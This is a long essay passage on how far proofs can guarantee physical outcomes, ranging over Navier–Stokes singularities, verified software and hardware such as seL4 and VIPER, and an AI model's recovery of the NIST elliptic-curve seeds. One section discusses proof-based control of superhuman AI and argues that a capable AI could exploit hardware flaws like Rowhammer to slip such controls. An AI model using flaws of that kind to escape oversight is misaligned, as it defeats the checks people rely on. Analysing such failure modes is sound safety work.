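Le Verrier left some of his most important premises unstated, such as that Newton's law needed no correction. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) offers a way to make such premises explicit. Douglas used Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions.

Douglas applied it to a result about Yang–Mills theories, a family of quantum theories that includes the accepted theory of the strong nuclear force. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the low-energy behaviour of a variant with extra symmetry, N = 2 SU(2) super-Yang–Mills theory. No known particles obey this variant, but physicists study it because they can solve it exactly. The strength of its force depends on a quantity u, which labels the possible states of empty space in the theory. Seiberg and Witten's solution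 equates that strength with a geometrical property of a curve whose shape changes with u.

Physicists trust the solution because independent methods agree on it, but they have no rigorous proof. They would first have to construct the theory mathematically, which is close to one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Douglas therefore wrote the physical reasoning as eight postulates, which in simplified form are:

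- **H0:** At low energies the theory reduces to a kind of electromagnetism, with electric and magnetic charges.
- **H1:** A single function determines the strength of the force, which also satisfies a positivity condition.
- **H2:** The low-energy description breaks down where a charged particle loses its mass.
- **H3:** Moving u in a circle round such a point transforms the theory's quantities in a way that the particle's charge fixes.
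- **H4:** Electric and magnetic descriptions are interchangeable.
- **H5:** A discrete symmetry survives quantum effects and rearranges the points of breakdown.
- **H6:** Where the force is weak, the answer matches a standard calculation plus corrections of a prescribed form.
- **H7:** Changing the theory's basic energy scale changes the answer in a prescribed way.

Lean confirmed that these postulates have exactly one solution, apart from the choice between equivalent electric and magnetic descriptions. The proofs also use Lean's three logical axioms and a few classical theorems that Douglas assumed without having Lean check them. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on except the postulates, which appear as conditions in the theorem itself. The uniqueness result is therefore a conditional, like the one the sealed machine could prove about rain on Tuesdays.

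The check does not establish that the postulates are true of super-Yang–Mills theory, that the theory exists, or that the postulates mean what their author intended. Lean accepted faulty early versions of both H6 and H5. In H6, a single free term could absorb any discrepancy, so every possible answer satisfied the postulate. H5 was too strict. It required a symmetry that takes four steps to return to the start, but in this theory the symmetry reverses the sign of u and returns after two. The real solution could not have met that condition, so a theorem that assumed it would not have applied to the solution.

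Douglas also tested the mathematical assumptions numerically, with 278 checks to 30 or 40 digits. One proposed set of axioms passed 62 such checks, but an AI reviewer still found three gaps in the axioms as stated. Such tests can catch errors in the mathematics, but they are not experiments on particles. Given suitable premises, Lean would have accepted Le Verrier's argument for Vulcan, and it would have accepted either 136 or 137, depending on which of Eddington's assumptions it was given. A reader could at least have seen from the list of assumptions what Eddington changed between the two.

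### Infinite speeds in water

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the equations could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, which a group of about 10,000 AI agents found in September. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

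Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with heavy AI assistance, that the same thing can happen without an outside force. They constructed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one exists near it. Both proofs have versions in Lean.

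These are theorems about functions that satisfy certain equations. To deduce something about water, we have to add two premises:

1. Water obeys the equations exactly, at every scale and every speed.
2. Some body of water starts in the state that the theorem describes and, in OpenAI's case, someone applies the required force.

It would follow that some water reaches infinite speed. No real fluid can, so at least one of the premises is false. We know from experiments on matter that the first is false, and the second may well be too, because the flows are so contrived.

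The equations treat a fluid as continuous, with a definite velocity at every point. In a real fluid, the velocity at a point is an average over many molecules around it. A cube of water 10 nanometres wide contains about 33,000 molecules, and a cube one nanometre wide contains about 33. A cube a tenth of a nanometre wide usually does not contain the centre of any molecule, so there is nothing to average. The vortex in the theorem shrinks below all these sizes, so the equations assign it a velocity at scales where water has none.

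The equations become inaccurate well before that, because they leave out the random jostling of molecules. At room temperature, the average velocity of the water in the 10-nanometre cube fluctuates by about 2 metres per second in each direction. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) notes that experimenters have observed the effects of such fluctuations at scales far larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions.

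*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) estimates what would happen if someone tried to make OpenAI's vortex in a laboratory. In a liquid, bubbles of vapour would form when the radius of the core was still about a millimetre, and in a gas, compression would interfere at a radius of about thirty micrometres, so the vortex would never reach molecular size. Before either happened, it would differ by only a few per cent from an ordinary collapsing swirl, and an experimenter would have trouble telling the two apart.

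We can get the opposite conclusion by starting from different premises. *Physical completion of the Navier-Stokes equations* (Braunstein, 2026) adds thermal noise to the equations and limits the detail to what a finite number of molecules could have. It proves that the resulting system never develops a singularity. This does not contradict the proofs of infinite speed, because they concern equations with no noise and unlimited detail. Braunstein's system is closer to water in these two respects, but that is a judgement about water, which none of these proofs can establish.

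A mathematician might try to deduce the first premise from the behaviour of molecules. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the Navier–Stokes equations, and other fluid equations, from Newton's laws for tiny hard spheres that collide without losing energy. The result holds in the limit as the spheres become ever smaller and more numerous, but a glass of water contains a finite number of molecules, which attract one another and are not hard spheres. The derivation helps to explain why the equations work so well for ordinary flows, but it does not make them exact for any real fluid.

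Engineers don't need the fluid equations to be exact. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations describe the physics well enough within a range of conditions. *Hydrodynamic Singularities* points out that some of their singularities correspond to visible events. When a tap drips, the equations predict that the neck of water above the drop will shrink to zero thickness in a finite time. The last stage of that prediction fails at molecular scale, but the drop does break off.

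## Proving how a real computer will behave

If deduction can predict how any physical object will behave, a computer is the best candidate, because engineers build computers to follow their rules exactly. Water, by comparison, follows the fluid equations only approximately. People who write software for aircraft and reactors would like to prove in advance that it will not fail. Program verification is the practice of proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do.

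Binary search shows how such a proof works. The program looks for a number in a sorted list. It keeps two positions, low and high, and checks the entry halfway between them, at (low + high) / 2. If that entry is too small, low moves to just above the middle, and if it is too big, high moves to just below it. To prove the program correct, we show that every step preserves one fact: if the number is in the list, it lies between low and high. The range between them also shrinks at every step, so the program must find the number or run out of places to look.

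Jon Bentley gave a proof like this in a chapter of *Programming Pearls*. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise recommended that chapter as a simple introduction to verification. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that Bentley's program contained an error, as did Bloch's own version in Java's standard library. Both programs stored positions in 32 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.8 billion, the sum should be 3 billion, but the computer gets −1,294,967,296. Half of that is still negative, and the list has no entry at a negative position. Bentley's proof was about whole numbers, but the computer's addition gives a different result when the sum is too large for 32 bits.

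The fix is to calculate low + (high − low) / 2, which never exceeds high. A new proof can use the rules of 32-bit addition, but it still needs the premise that the circuits follow those rules.

### Fetzer's argument

Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science. In principle, he thought, people can find out everything a program will do from its text, by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program Verification* (1988), replied that a completely reliable method of this kind was "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument goes roughly like this:

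1. A proof about a program shows what follows from the rules of an abstract machine. We lay down those rules by definition, so the proof can be conclusive.
2. A program inside a computer is a physical thing, and it causes the computer to do one thing rather than another.
3. Whether the computer follows the abstract machine's rules is an empirical question.
4. We can answer empirical questions only from experience, and never with certainty.
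5. So no proof can guarantee what the computer will do.

Likewise, the sealed theorem prover could prove what program p prints after n steps, but not that any physical object runs p.

Hoare's claim was more careful than Fetzer's readers might have thought, because it included the words "in any given environment". The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter to Barwise that people had been leaving those words out when they quoted it. Barwise answered that "environment" is ambiguous. Fetzer's objection applies if it means the actual computer and its surroundings. If it means a mathematical description of them, Hoare was right, but only about the description.

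Some critics offer a counterexample to Fetzer's conclusion. We can prove, without examining a refrigerator, that it meets the specification "it keeps food cold or it does not". The example is sound because every possible refrigerator meets that specification, but this also makes the specification useless to customers. Fetzer's argument still applies to any specification that a broken refrigerator could violate.

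### Whether anyone had promised certainty

In March 1989, *Communications of the ACM*, which had published Fetzer's paper, printed *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter from Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other verification researchers. They said Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because their field had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare had promised one.

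Careful texts on program verification had disclaimed certainty, but the ambition that Fetzer attacked was real. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), an exchange with Fetzer on the Usenet discussion network, Charlie Martin quoted a 1985 text by Donald Good, one of the ten. Good had warned that a proved program may still misbehave if its specification is wrong or incomplete, or if the hardware or the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, malfunctions. But Martin also cited Hoare's statement that a proved program needs no tests, which Martin called folly. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), a draft reply to Fetzer by the computer scientist John McCarthy, likewise gave the goal of verification as eliminating tests on particular cases. It then listed several ways in which a verified program could fail, such as an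 error in the manual that describes the machine.

Other critics accepted that the guarantee is conditional but denied that this matters much. Barwise reports that William Bevier and two colleagues argued that a physical logic gate differs so little from its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection is inconsequential. They said that anyone who denied the connection between the two would have to give up physics too. Barwise agreed that verification is applied mathematics, and he thought models of computers were better than most because people built the computers and know how they work. He worried more about a computer's users and surroundings, which are much harder to model.

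McCarthy explained this with a program that controls landings at an airport. Whether it gives the right instructions for the signals it receives is a mathematical question, but whether the planes land safely also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and whether all the planes are using the system. Any proof that they land safely would have to be made within a theory of pilots and planes.

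A discussion of radiotherapy accidents in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), another Usenet thread, shows how easily a program can meet its specification and still kill people. Ralph Johnson suggested putting a check in the one routine that turns on the beam, so that the beam's power could never exceed a fixed limit. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, replied that the machine had emitted the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have weakened it before it reached the patient.

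In the same thread, Fetzer restated his view that proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about a program's performance. He said engineers should use them alongside other methods, with more testing where lives depend on the result. Martin agreed with almost all of this.

Tests check the real machine in only a few cases, so they can miss failures in the others. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the example of a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Similarly, Bentley's search program passes every test on lists of fewer than a billion entries. A proof covers every case, but only for a model of the machine.

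### The VIPER microprocessor

As this argument went on, companies were selling a processor called VIPER as a verified chip. Researchers at the British defence ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They kept it simple, and made it stop if it detected an error in itself. They described the design at four levels:

- The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers, the processor's own small stores.
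- The major state level breaks each instruction into a sequence of events.
- The block model describes units such as the arithmetic unit, and how information passes between them.
- The gate level is the circuit design.

Avra Cohn's *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987) described a machine-generated proof that the major state level agrees with the top level. A year later, her *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* reported a partly completed proof for the block model. She had worked out what each instruction does in that model but had not finished comparing the results with the top level. Her project did not include the gate level.

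The finished proof also established less than it might seem to. Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same symbol stood for the arithmetic unit in both descriptions, so the proof did not cover how the unit calculates. It would also have held for a processor that added 2 and 2 to get 5. The top-level description also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no comparison with it could show that resetting works.

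Cohn argued that nobody can verify a chip or an intention, because verifiers prove only that two descriptions agree, and either may be wrong. She found errors in both upper levels of VIPER's description that the designers had not intended. The chips did not contain these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. VIPER's designers recall in *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER* that they decided in 1984 to make chips as a demonstration, and production was under way before Cambridge began work on the major state level. Cohn also swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. She deduced plausible results from the faulty version and discovered the mistake only later, by chance.

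In *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. That same year Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence over its claims about the proof. Charter went out of business before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. The advertising was wrong regardless of Fetzer's objection, because nobody had finished the mathematics.

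### The assumptions behind seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof for seL4, a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. They proved that the code does only what its specification allows. If their assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash or write past the end of a block of memory. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof found another 144.

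Later proofs showed that seL4 stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. Together, the proofs relied on these main assumptions:

| Assumption | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Researchers checked the compiled code for one type of processor in 2013 |
| A few hundred lines written directly in processor instructions are correct | Still an assumption |
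| The boot code starts the kernel in a correct state | Still an assumption |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Largely still an assumption |
| Devices do not overwrite memory without the kernel's control | Depends on the machine |
| The processor and memory work as their manuals describe | False for some hardware |
| Programs cannot learn secrets by timing the processor | False for most modern processors |

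The proof resembles an induction. It shows that if the kernel is in a good state, it will still be in one after the next operation. The boot code matters because it has to put the kernel in a good state at the start.

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can change memory it has no access to. Reading one row of a memory chip more than a hundred thousand times in quick succession can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. They found this fault, now called Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A proof about a kernel assumes that stored values stay the same until something writes over them. If a bit flips in the table that records which program owns which memory, even a correct kernel will enforce the wrong permissions.

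The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in 2018, use timing. Modern processors save time by starting work before determining whether it is needed or allowed. They cancel the result if it is not, but the cancelled work leaves traces in the cache, and a program can infer secrets by timing its later memory requests. The seL4 theorems remained true because the proof of confidentiality had explicitly excluded timing. But a customer who thought the proof ruled out every way for one program to read another's data would have been wrong.

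In 2024, researchers in Germany reported GhostWrite, a flaw in some RISC-V processors made by the Chinese company T-Head. Faulty instructions on these chips write straight to physical memory and bypass the address tables, so a kernel can't protect programs by setting up those tables correctly.

Five assumptions remain if we leave aside the compiler and timing. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has a probability of at least 95%, by the sum rule for uncertain premises. But an engineer who estimates those chances from ordinary use will underestimate the risk from an attacker, who looks for conditions in which an assumption fails. Rowhammer, for example, deliberately causes bit flips of a kind that seldom happen by accident.

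The seL4 developers still test their kernel. Klein told Paulson that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the speed of the verified code, and whether the functions it offers to other programs are the ones they intended.

### Bugs where the proof ends

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Most occurred where verified code interacted with something unverified, such as the network or the disk. Chapar, for example, could lose consistency if the network delivered the same message twice. Other bugs were in the specifications and in the tools that ran the proofs.

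Paulson cites a similar finding about CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers who tested it found bugs only in its unverified parts. He concludes that bugs do not turn up in verified code. This is good evidence that proofs work for the code itself, and it contradicts any reading of Fetzer on which proofs are useless.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens attacked WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks. Researchers had proved that the exchange between a device and a network keeps the encryption key secret. Without learning the key, Vanhoef and Piessens made devices reinstall it, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat. This let them decrypt some of the traffic. The theorem was still true, but it did not cover when a device should install the key.

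### Proofs of safety for AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using proofs to control AI systems more capable than people. Powerful computers would run a program only after their hardware had checked a proof that it meets a safety specification. The AI that wrote the program would not have to be trusted, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. One checker for a large library of mathematics is only 300 lines long. They would extend the rule to other equipment, so that a machine that makes DNA would not fill an order without a proof of safety.

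They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, and they compare the limits set by such hardware to laws of physics. The comparison assumes that the hardware works as its designers described it. Their proof would show only that a machine matching the description cannot run a forbidden program. Rowhammer and GhostWrite were unexpected ways in which real machines differed from their descriptions, and a very capable AI would be good at finding more.

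Critics have mostly attacked the premises about the world outside the computer. One points out that programmers can already prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but they cannot prove that it will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an internet server. They would have to list every way the program could do harm, and they do not know them all. The critic expects the problem to be far worse for DNA, because biologists have no description of the human body as exact as the server's code.

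Omohundro has replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in daily life, and that engineers have tested their models of fluids, materials and circuits against experiments. He also argues that although no method can verify every program, nobody needs one, because people can design systems that are easy to verify.

The two sides then disagreed about how well physicists can connect the levels. A sceptic argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure. A defender answered that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out. For example, they leave out the gravity between water molecules when calculating the freezing point because they know it is far too weak to matter.

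Omohundro's reply leaves the premises empirical. Physicists tested their theory by experiment, and even a perfect theory would not tell a proof checker which molecules are in a particular person's lungs. The reply amounts to Barwise's 1989 defence of verification, that engineers can rely on a well-tested model. That defence is good for bridges, which face roughly the loads that engineers expect, but weaker against an opponent who can choose conditions that nobody has tested. Omohundro proposes proving that a specified class of attackers cannot succeed, but whether a given AI belongs to that class is also an empirical question.

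*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, states the dependence openly. Their scheme combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the model.

Finding the proofs now looks like the easier part. Tegmark and Omohundro admitted in 2023 that AI could not yet do all the proving they needed, but AI systems have since found machine-checked proofs as hard as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, and that writing the right specification would become the hard part. For the DNA machine, someone would have to specify "harmless" and supply premises about what each sequence does in human cells. The checker would reject an order with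 a gap in its proof, but it would accept one with a valid proof based on a false premise about the cells.

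## A historical fact recovered from published numbers

Engineers can deduce what a computer will print if it follows the rules of its program. People can sometimes reason backwards, from what a computer printed long ago to what it was doing then. On 16 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that an internal version of its language model, Claude, had done this with numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied in the late 1990s.

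### The seeds and the suspicion

Websites and messaging services sign digital messages with a method called ECDSA. It relies on an elliptic curve, the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. Each user multiplies a fixed point on the curve, the base point, by a secret number and publishes the result. The method is secure only if attackers cannot calculate the secret number from the published result.

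The number b comes from a seed, a string of 160 bits. For P-256, one of the curves that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000, the seed is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90 in hexadecimal. The hash function SHA-1 scrambles the seed, and the result fixes b. Nobody can steer the output of a good hash function, so a designer cannot choose b first and then find a seed that produces it. But a designer who knew of a secret weakness could try many seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve. If one curve in a million were weak, this would take about a million tries.

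According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA provided the seeds without explanation. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that suspicion grew because of another NIST standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Many cryptographers came to believe that the NSA had given that generator a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

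The best available story came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He had forgotten the wording, as had the colleague who wrote the code, and he died in 2023. Later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a prize for the missing phrases. People who hashed likely jokes, including some at Anthropic, calculated correctly but found no match because they had started from a false memory.

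### From the seeds to the clock

An Anthropic employee asked the model how the NSA had generated the seeds of five curves, without giving it hints, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model had the published seeds, the published rules for turning them into curves, and whatever it had learned in training about 1990s software. It guessed that the original program used a random number generator from the standard library of the programming language C.

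Generators of this kind apply a fixed rule to a stored number, the state. Their outputs are not really random, since the same starting state always gives the same outputs. In a toy version, the state is a single digit, and the rule is to multiply it by 7, add 3 and keep the last digit. Starting from 5, this gives 8, 9 and 6. The rule also works backwards. Subtracting 3, multiplying by 3 and keeping the last digit takes 6 back to 9, then to 8, then to 5.

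The C generator lrand48 has a state of 48 bits. At each step it multiplies the state by 25,214,903,917, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits. A program starts it by calling srand48, which, according to its manual page, copies a 32-bit start value into the upper part of the state and fills the other 16 bits with a constant.

The model got from the seeds to the start values in four steps:

1. It wrote a scanner that compared the seeds with 34 possible combinations of generators.
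2. It found a clue. NIST had published ten seeds, five for curves like P-256 and five for another kind, called binary curves. In four of the binary seeds, each of the five 32-bit blocks begins with a zero. A random seed has this property with probability 1/32, and the chance that at least four out of ten random seeds have it is about 1 in 5,810. The generator lrand48 produces this pattern because it returns only 31 bits, which leaves the first bit of a 32-bit block at zero.
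3. For P-256 and the curves like it, the program had kept only one byte of each output, so 40 of the 48 bits of each state were missing. The model recovered them with the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding small unknowns that satisfy a set of linear equations.
4. It ran the generator backwards to a state of the form that a start value produces. The start values were Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since the beginning of 1970.

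The start value for P-256 is 871,696,354, or 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program drew 20 bytes at a time, tried each group as a seed, and moved on if the curve was unsuitable. The published seed was its 1,842nd candidate.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the result by reimplementing the algorithm in another programming language, Go. His program reproduced the five NIST seeds and five more from a related standard, ANSI X9.62, from only six start values.

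| Start of run (UTC) | Published seeds | Suitable candidates passed over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | Three ANSI seeds | 5 |
| 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192 and two ANSI seeds | 2 |
| 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 | 0 |
| 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 | 1 |
| 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 | 0 |
| 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 | 3 |

Anthropic's team won the prize and gave it to the Internet Security Research Group, a charity. Donating the prize tripled it to $36,864. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) thanked the team on the charity's behalf.

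### What the match proves

The sealed machine could prove from the Peano axioms that this program, started with 871,696,354, produces the P-256 seed as its 1,842nd candidate, because that is a statement of arithmetic. It does not follow that the NSA ran the program in August 1997, which is a statement about the past. The seed could have come from somewhere else and matched by chance.

There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so if we allow 10,000 candidates per second, the program could have produced at most about 6 × 10¹¹ different seeds. The probability that a random seed is one of these is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁶.

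Suppose we loosen the test and count a match with any state of the generator, whatever the start value. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* notes that each recovered state regenerates all 160 bits of its seed. A state has only 48 bits, so even the best-fitting state leaves 112 bits to match by chance. The probability of that is at most 1 in 2¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³. Trying 34 combinations of generators barely changes this probability, and the match occurred for ten seeds.

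Even if someone had put the odds that the NSA used this generator at one in a million, a single match would raise them to about 5 × 10²⁷ to one over random seeds or hashed jokes. This is still inference to the best explanation, but historians rarely have evidence this strong.

A separate argument suggests that the start values came from a clock. If someone had typed in six arbitrary 32-bit numbers, the chance that all six, read as timestamps, would fall in 1997 and 1998 is about one in 100 billion. The dates also need interpretation. The start values for the binary seeds correspond to February 1984, before anyone had proposed using elliptic curves in cryptography. Doubling the values gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading. The case for doubling depends on knowing the history of cryptography.

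An NSA employee could still have run the program at many different times and published only the results that suited the agency, and the match would be just as good. Valsorda limits this possibility by counting the available choices. Choosing any second in two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates would have given about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. A technique that Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 for planting a weakness would have used 70 bits. But a billion options would be plenty if one curve in a million were secretly weak. The main argument against such a common weakness comes from Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who in 2015 found it implausible that the NSA had known of a weakness that other cryptographers had missed for so many years.

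The program found 21 suitable seeds in these runs, but the standards contain only ten of them, and the reason is unknown. Valsorda wonders whether a bug made one of the checks fail about half the time. Infobae also lists as unexplained the seed of the binary curve B-163 and the base points of four of the five NIST curves like P-256.

Inc. Russia, citing the news site CoinDesk, reports that the model briefly raised the possibility in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. The model then estimated the chance of an accidental match at about one in a million and concluded that the result was real. The low chance of an accident isn't enough to support that conclusion, because someone designing a test could have made up "published seeds" with lrand48, and they would have matched just as well. To rule that out, the model would have to compare the seeds with ones it remembered from its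 training data, or look them up.

### Deduction and new information

NIST published the seeds in 2000, when the rules of lrand48 were already public. Anyone could have deduced the match from then on, but apparently nobody did until 2026. This is an example of an old puzzle, which Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel put as a dilemma in their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. If the premises do not contain the conclusion, the argument is invalid, but if they do, it seems to give us nothing new.

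Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap accepted the second half of the dilemma in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. Suppose it may or may not be raining, windy and cold, which makes eight combinations, and we treat them as equally probable. The information in a statement A is

inf(A) = −log₂ p(A),

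where p(A) is the probability of A. "It is raining" leaves four of the eight combinations, so it carries one bit. "It is raining and windy" leaves two, so it carries two bits.

If A entails C, then A already excludes every combination that C excludes. "A and C" therefore has the same probability as A alone, and C adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This is true of every valid argument, so no deduction adds information. A contradiction excludes everything and so has the maximum content, which Bar-Hillel and Carnap described as being "too informative to be true".

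Bar-Hillel and Carnap intended their measure of information for an ideal receiver that knows all the logical consequences of what it has been told. Factoring shows how far people are from this ideal. With a little patience, anyone can find that 8,051 is 83 × 97. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number that had been public since 1991, and the work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Multiplying the two factors takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. By Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, the factors added no information to the number, but nobody who had seen only the number knew what they were.

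### Surface information and depth information

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. In the 1960s and 1970s, he developed a measure on which some deductions do add information. For a sentence in first-order logic, he listed descriptions of the kinds of world it allows, all at a fixed level of detail. Some of these descriptions contradict themselves. A reasoner can find the obvious contradictions by checking whether the parts of a description fit together, but can find others only by adding detail, which means considering more individuals at once.

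Depth information is calculated by counting only consistent descriptions as possibilities, so it corresponds to Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure. The calculation of surface information also includes inconsistent descriptions whose contradictions are not obvious.

In a simplified example, 16 descriptions have equal weight and no obvious contradiction, and the premises allow eight of them. The surface information in the premises is log₂(16/8), which is one bit. A reasoner then works through the descriptions in more detail and finds that four of those eight are contradictory. The premises now allow four of the remaining 12, so their surface information is log₂(12/4), or about 1.6 bits. If those 12 are all consistent, the depth information was about 1.6 bits from the start.

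No general method can calculate depth information, because it would have to detect every contradiction in first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Real reasoners therefore have to work with surface information.

Hintikka thought this also explained why Kant had called mathematics synthetic. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, Kant's geometer draws a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. The proof depends on this line, but it isn't part of the triangle or the theorem, so in Hintikka's terms the geometer has introduced a new individual.

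Factoring is a problem for this account. Whether a particular 250-digit number has a particular factor depends on a finite number of binary digits, so we can write the question using only "and", "or" and "not". Hintikka's measure gives no surface information to such deductions, because they introduce no new individuals. It would therefore count the factors as no more informative than Bar-Hillel and Carnap did. The same is true of the match between a seed and a start value.

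Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi raised this objection in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009). They proposed grading such deductions by how many nested temporary assumptions a reasoner has to keep in mind. Suppose the key is in the drawer or Ben has it, and also that the key is in the drawer or Ben does not have it. We assume first that Ben has it, then that he does not, and conclude both times that the key is in the drawer. This takes one level of assumption. Harder problems need more levels, and the work grows quickly with each one.

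### Information for a reasoner with limited time

More recent measures include the reasoner's computing power in the definition. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start with a set V of predictors that the reasoner is able to run. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that the best predictor in V has about Y without seeing X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty of the best one that does see X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948.

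Let n be the product of two random thousand-digit primes, and suppose we want to know whether the smaller prime, p, leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by four. Since n determines p, n carries about one bit of Shannon information about the answer. But if no predictor in V can do better than guessing, the usable information is zero. Once someone has factored n and written p beside it, the usable information rises to about one bit. Deduction can therefore increase usable information, even though no amount of processing can increase the Shannon information that n carries about p.

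*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, divides data into structure that an observer with limited time can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. The output of a good generator falls almost entirely into the remainder. The ten published seeds looked like 1,600 random bits. We can now describe them with a short program and 322 bits of data, made up of six 32-bit start values and ten 13-bit candidate numbers.

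These measures suit factoring better than they suit the seeds. Searching every second of 1997 and 1998, with 10,000 candidates of 20 bytes for each second, takes about 1.3 × 10¹³ steps of the generator. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in three and a half hours, so the searchers had enough computing power. The match remained unknown for so long because they were testing the wrong hypothesis. Neither measure accounts for this, because both are based on the best program that runs within the time limit, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

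The seeds and the rules of lrand48 do not, however, entail the historical claim that the NSA made these seeds with lrand48. The claim therefore adds information to those premises even on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, though only a tiny fraction of a bit if the premises already make it almost certain. Their ideal receiver would have been almost certain of it as soon as NIST published the seeds, if it had considered that the seeds might come from a C generator and a clock.

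## A few frames of a falling apple

The seeds of the US curves were public for 26 years before anyone tried the right hypothesis about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people waste most of their evidence like this. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He added that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

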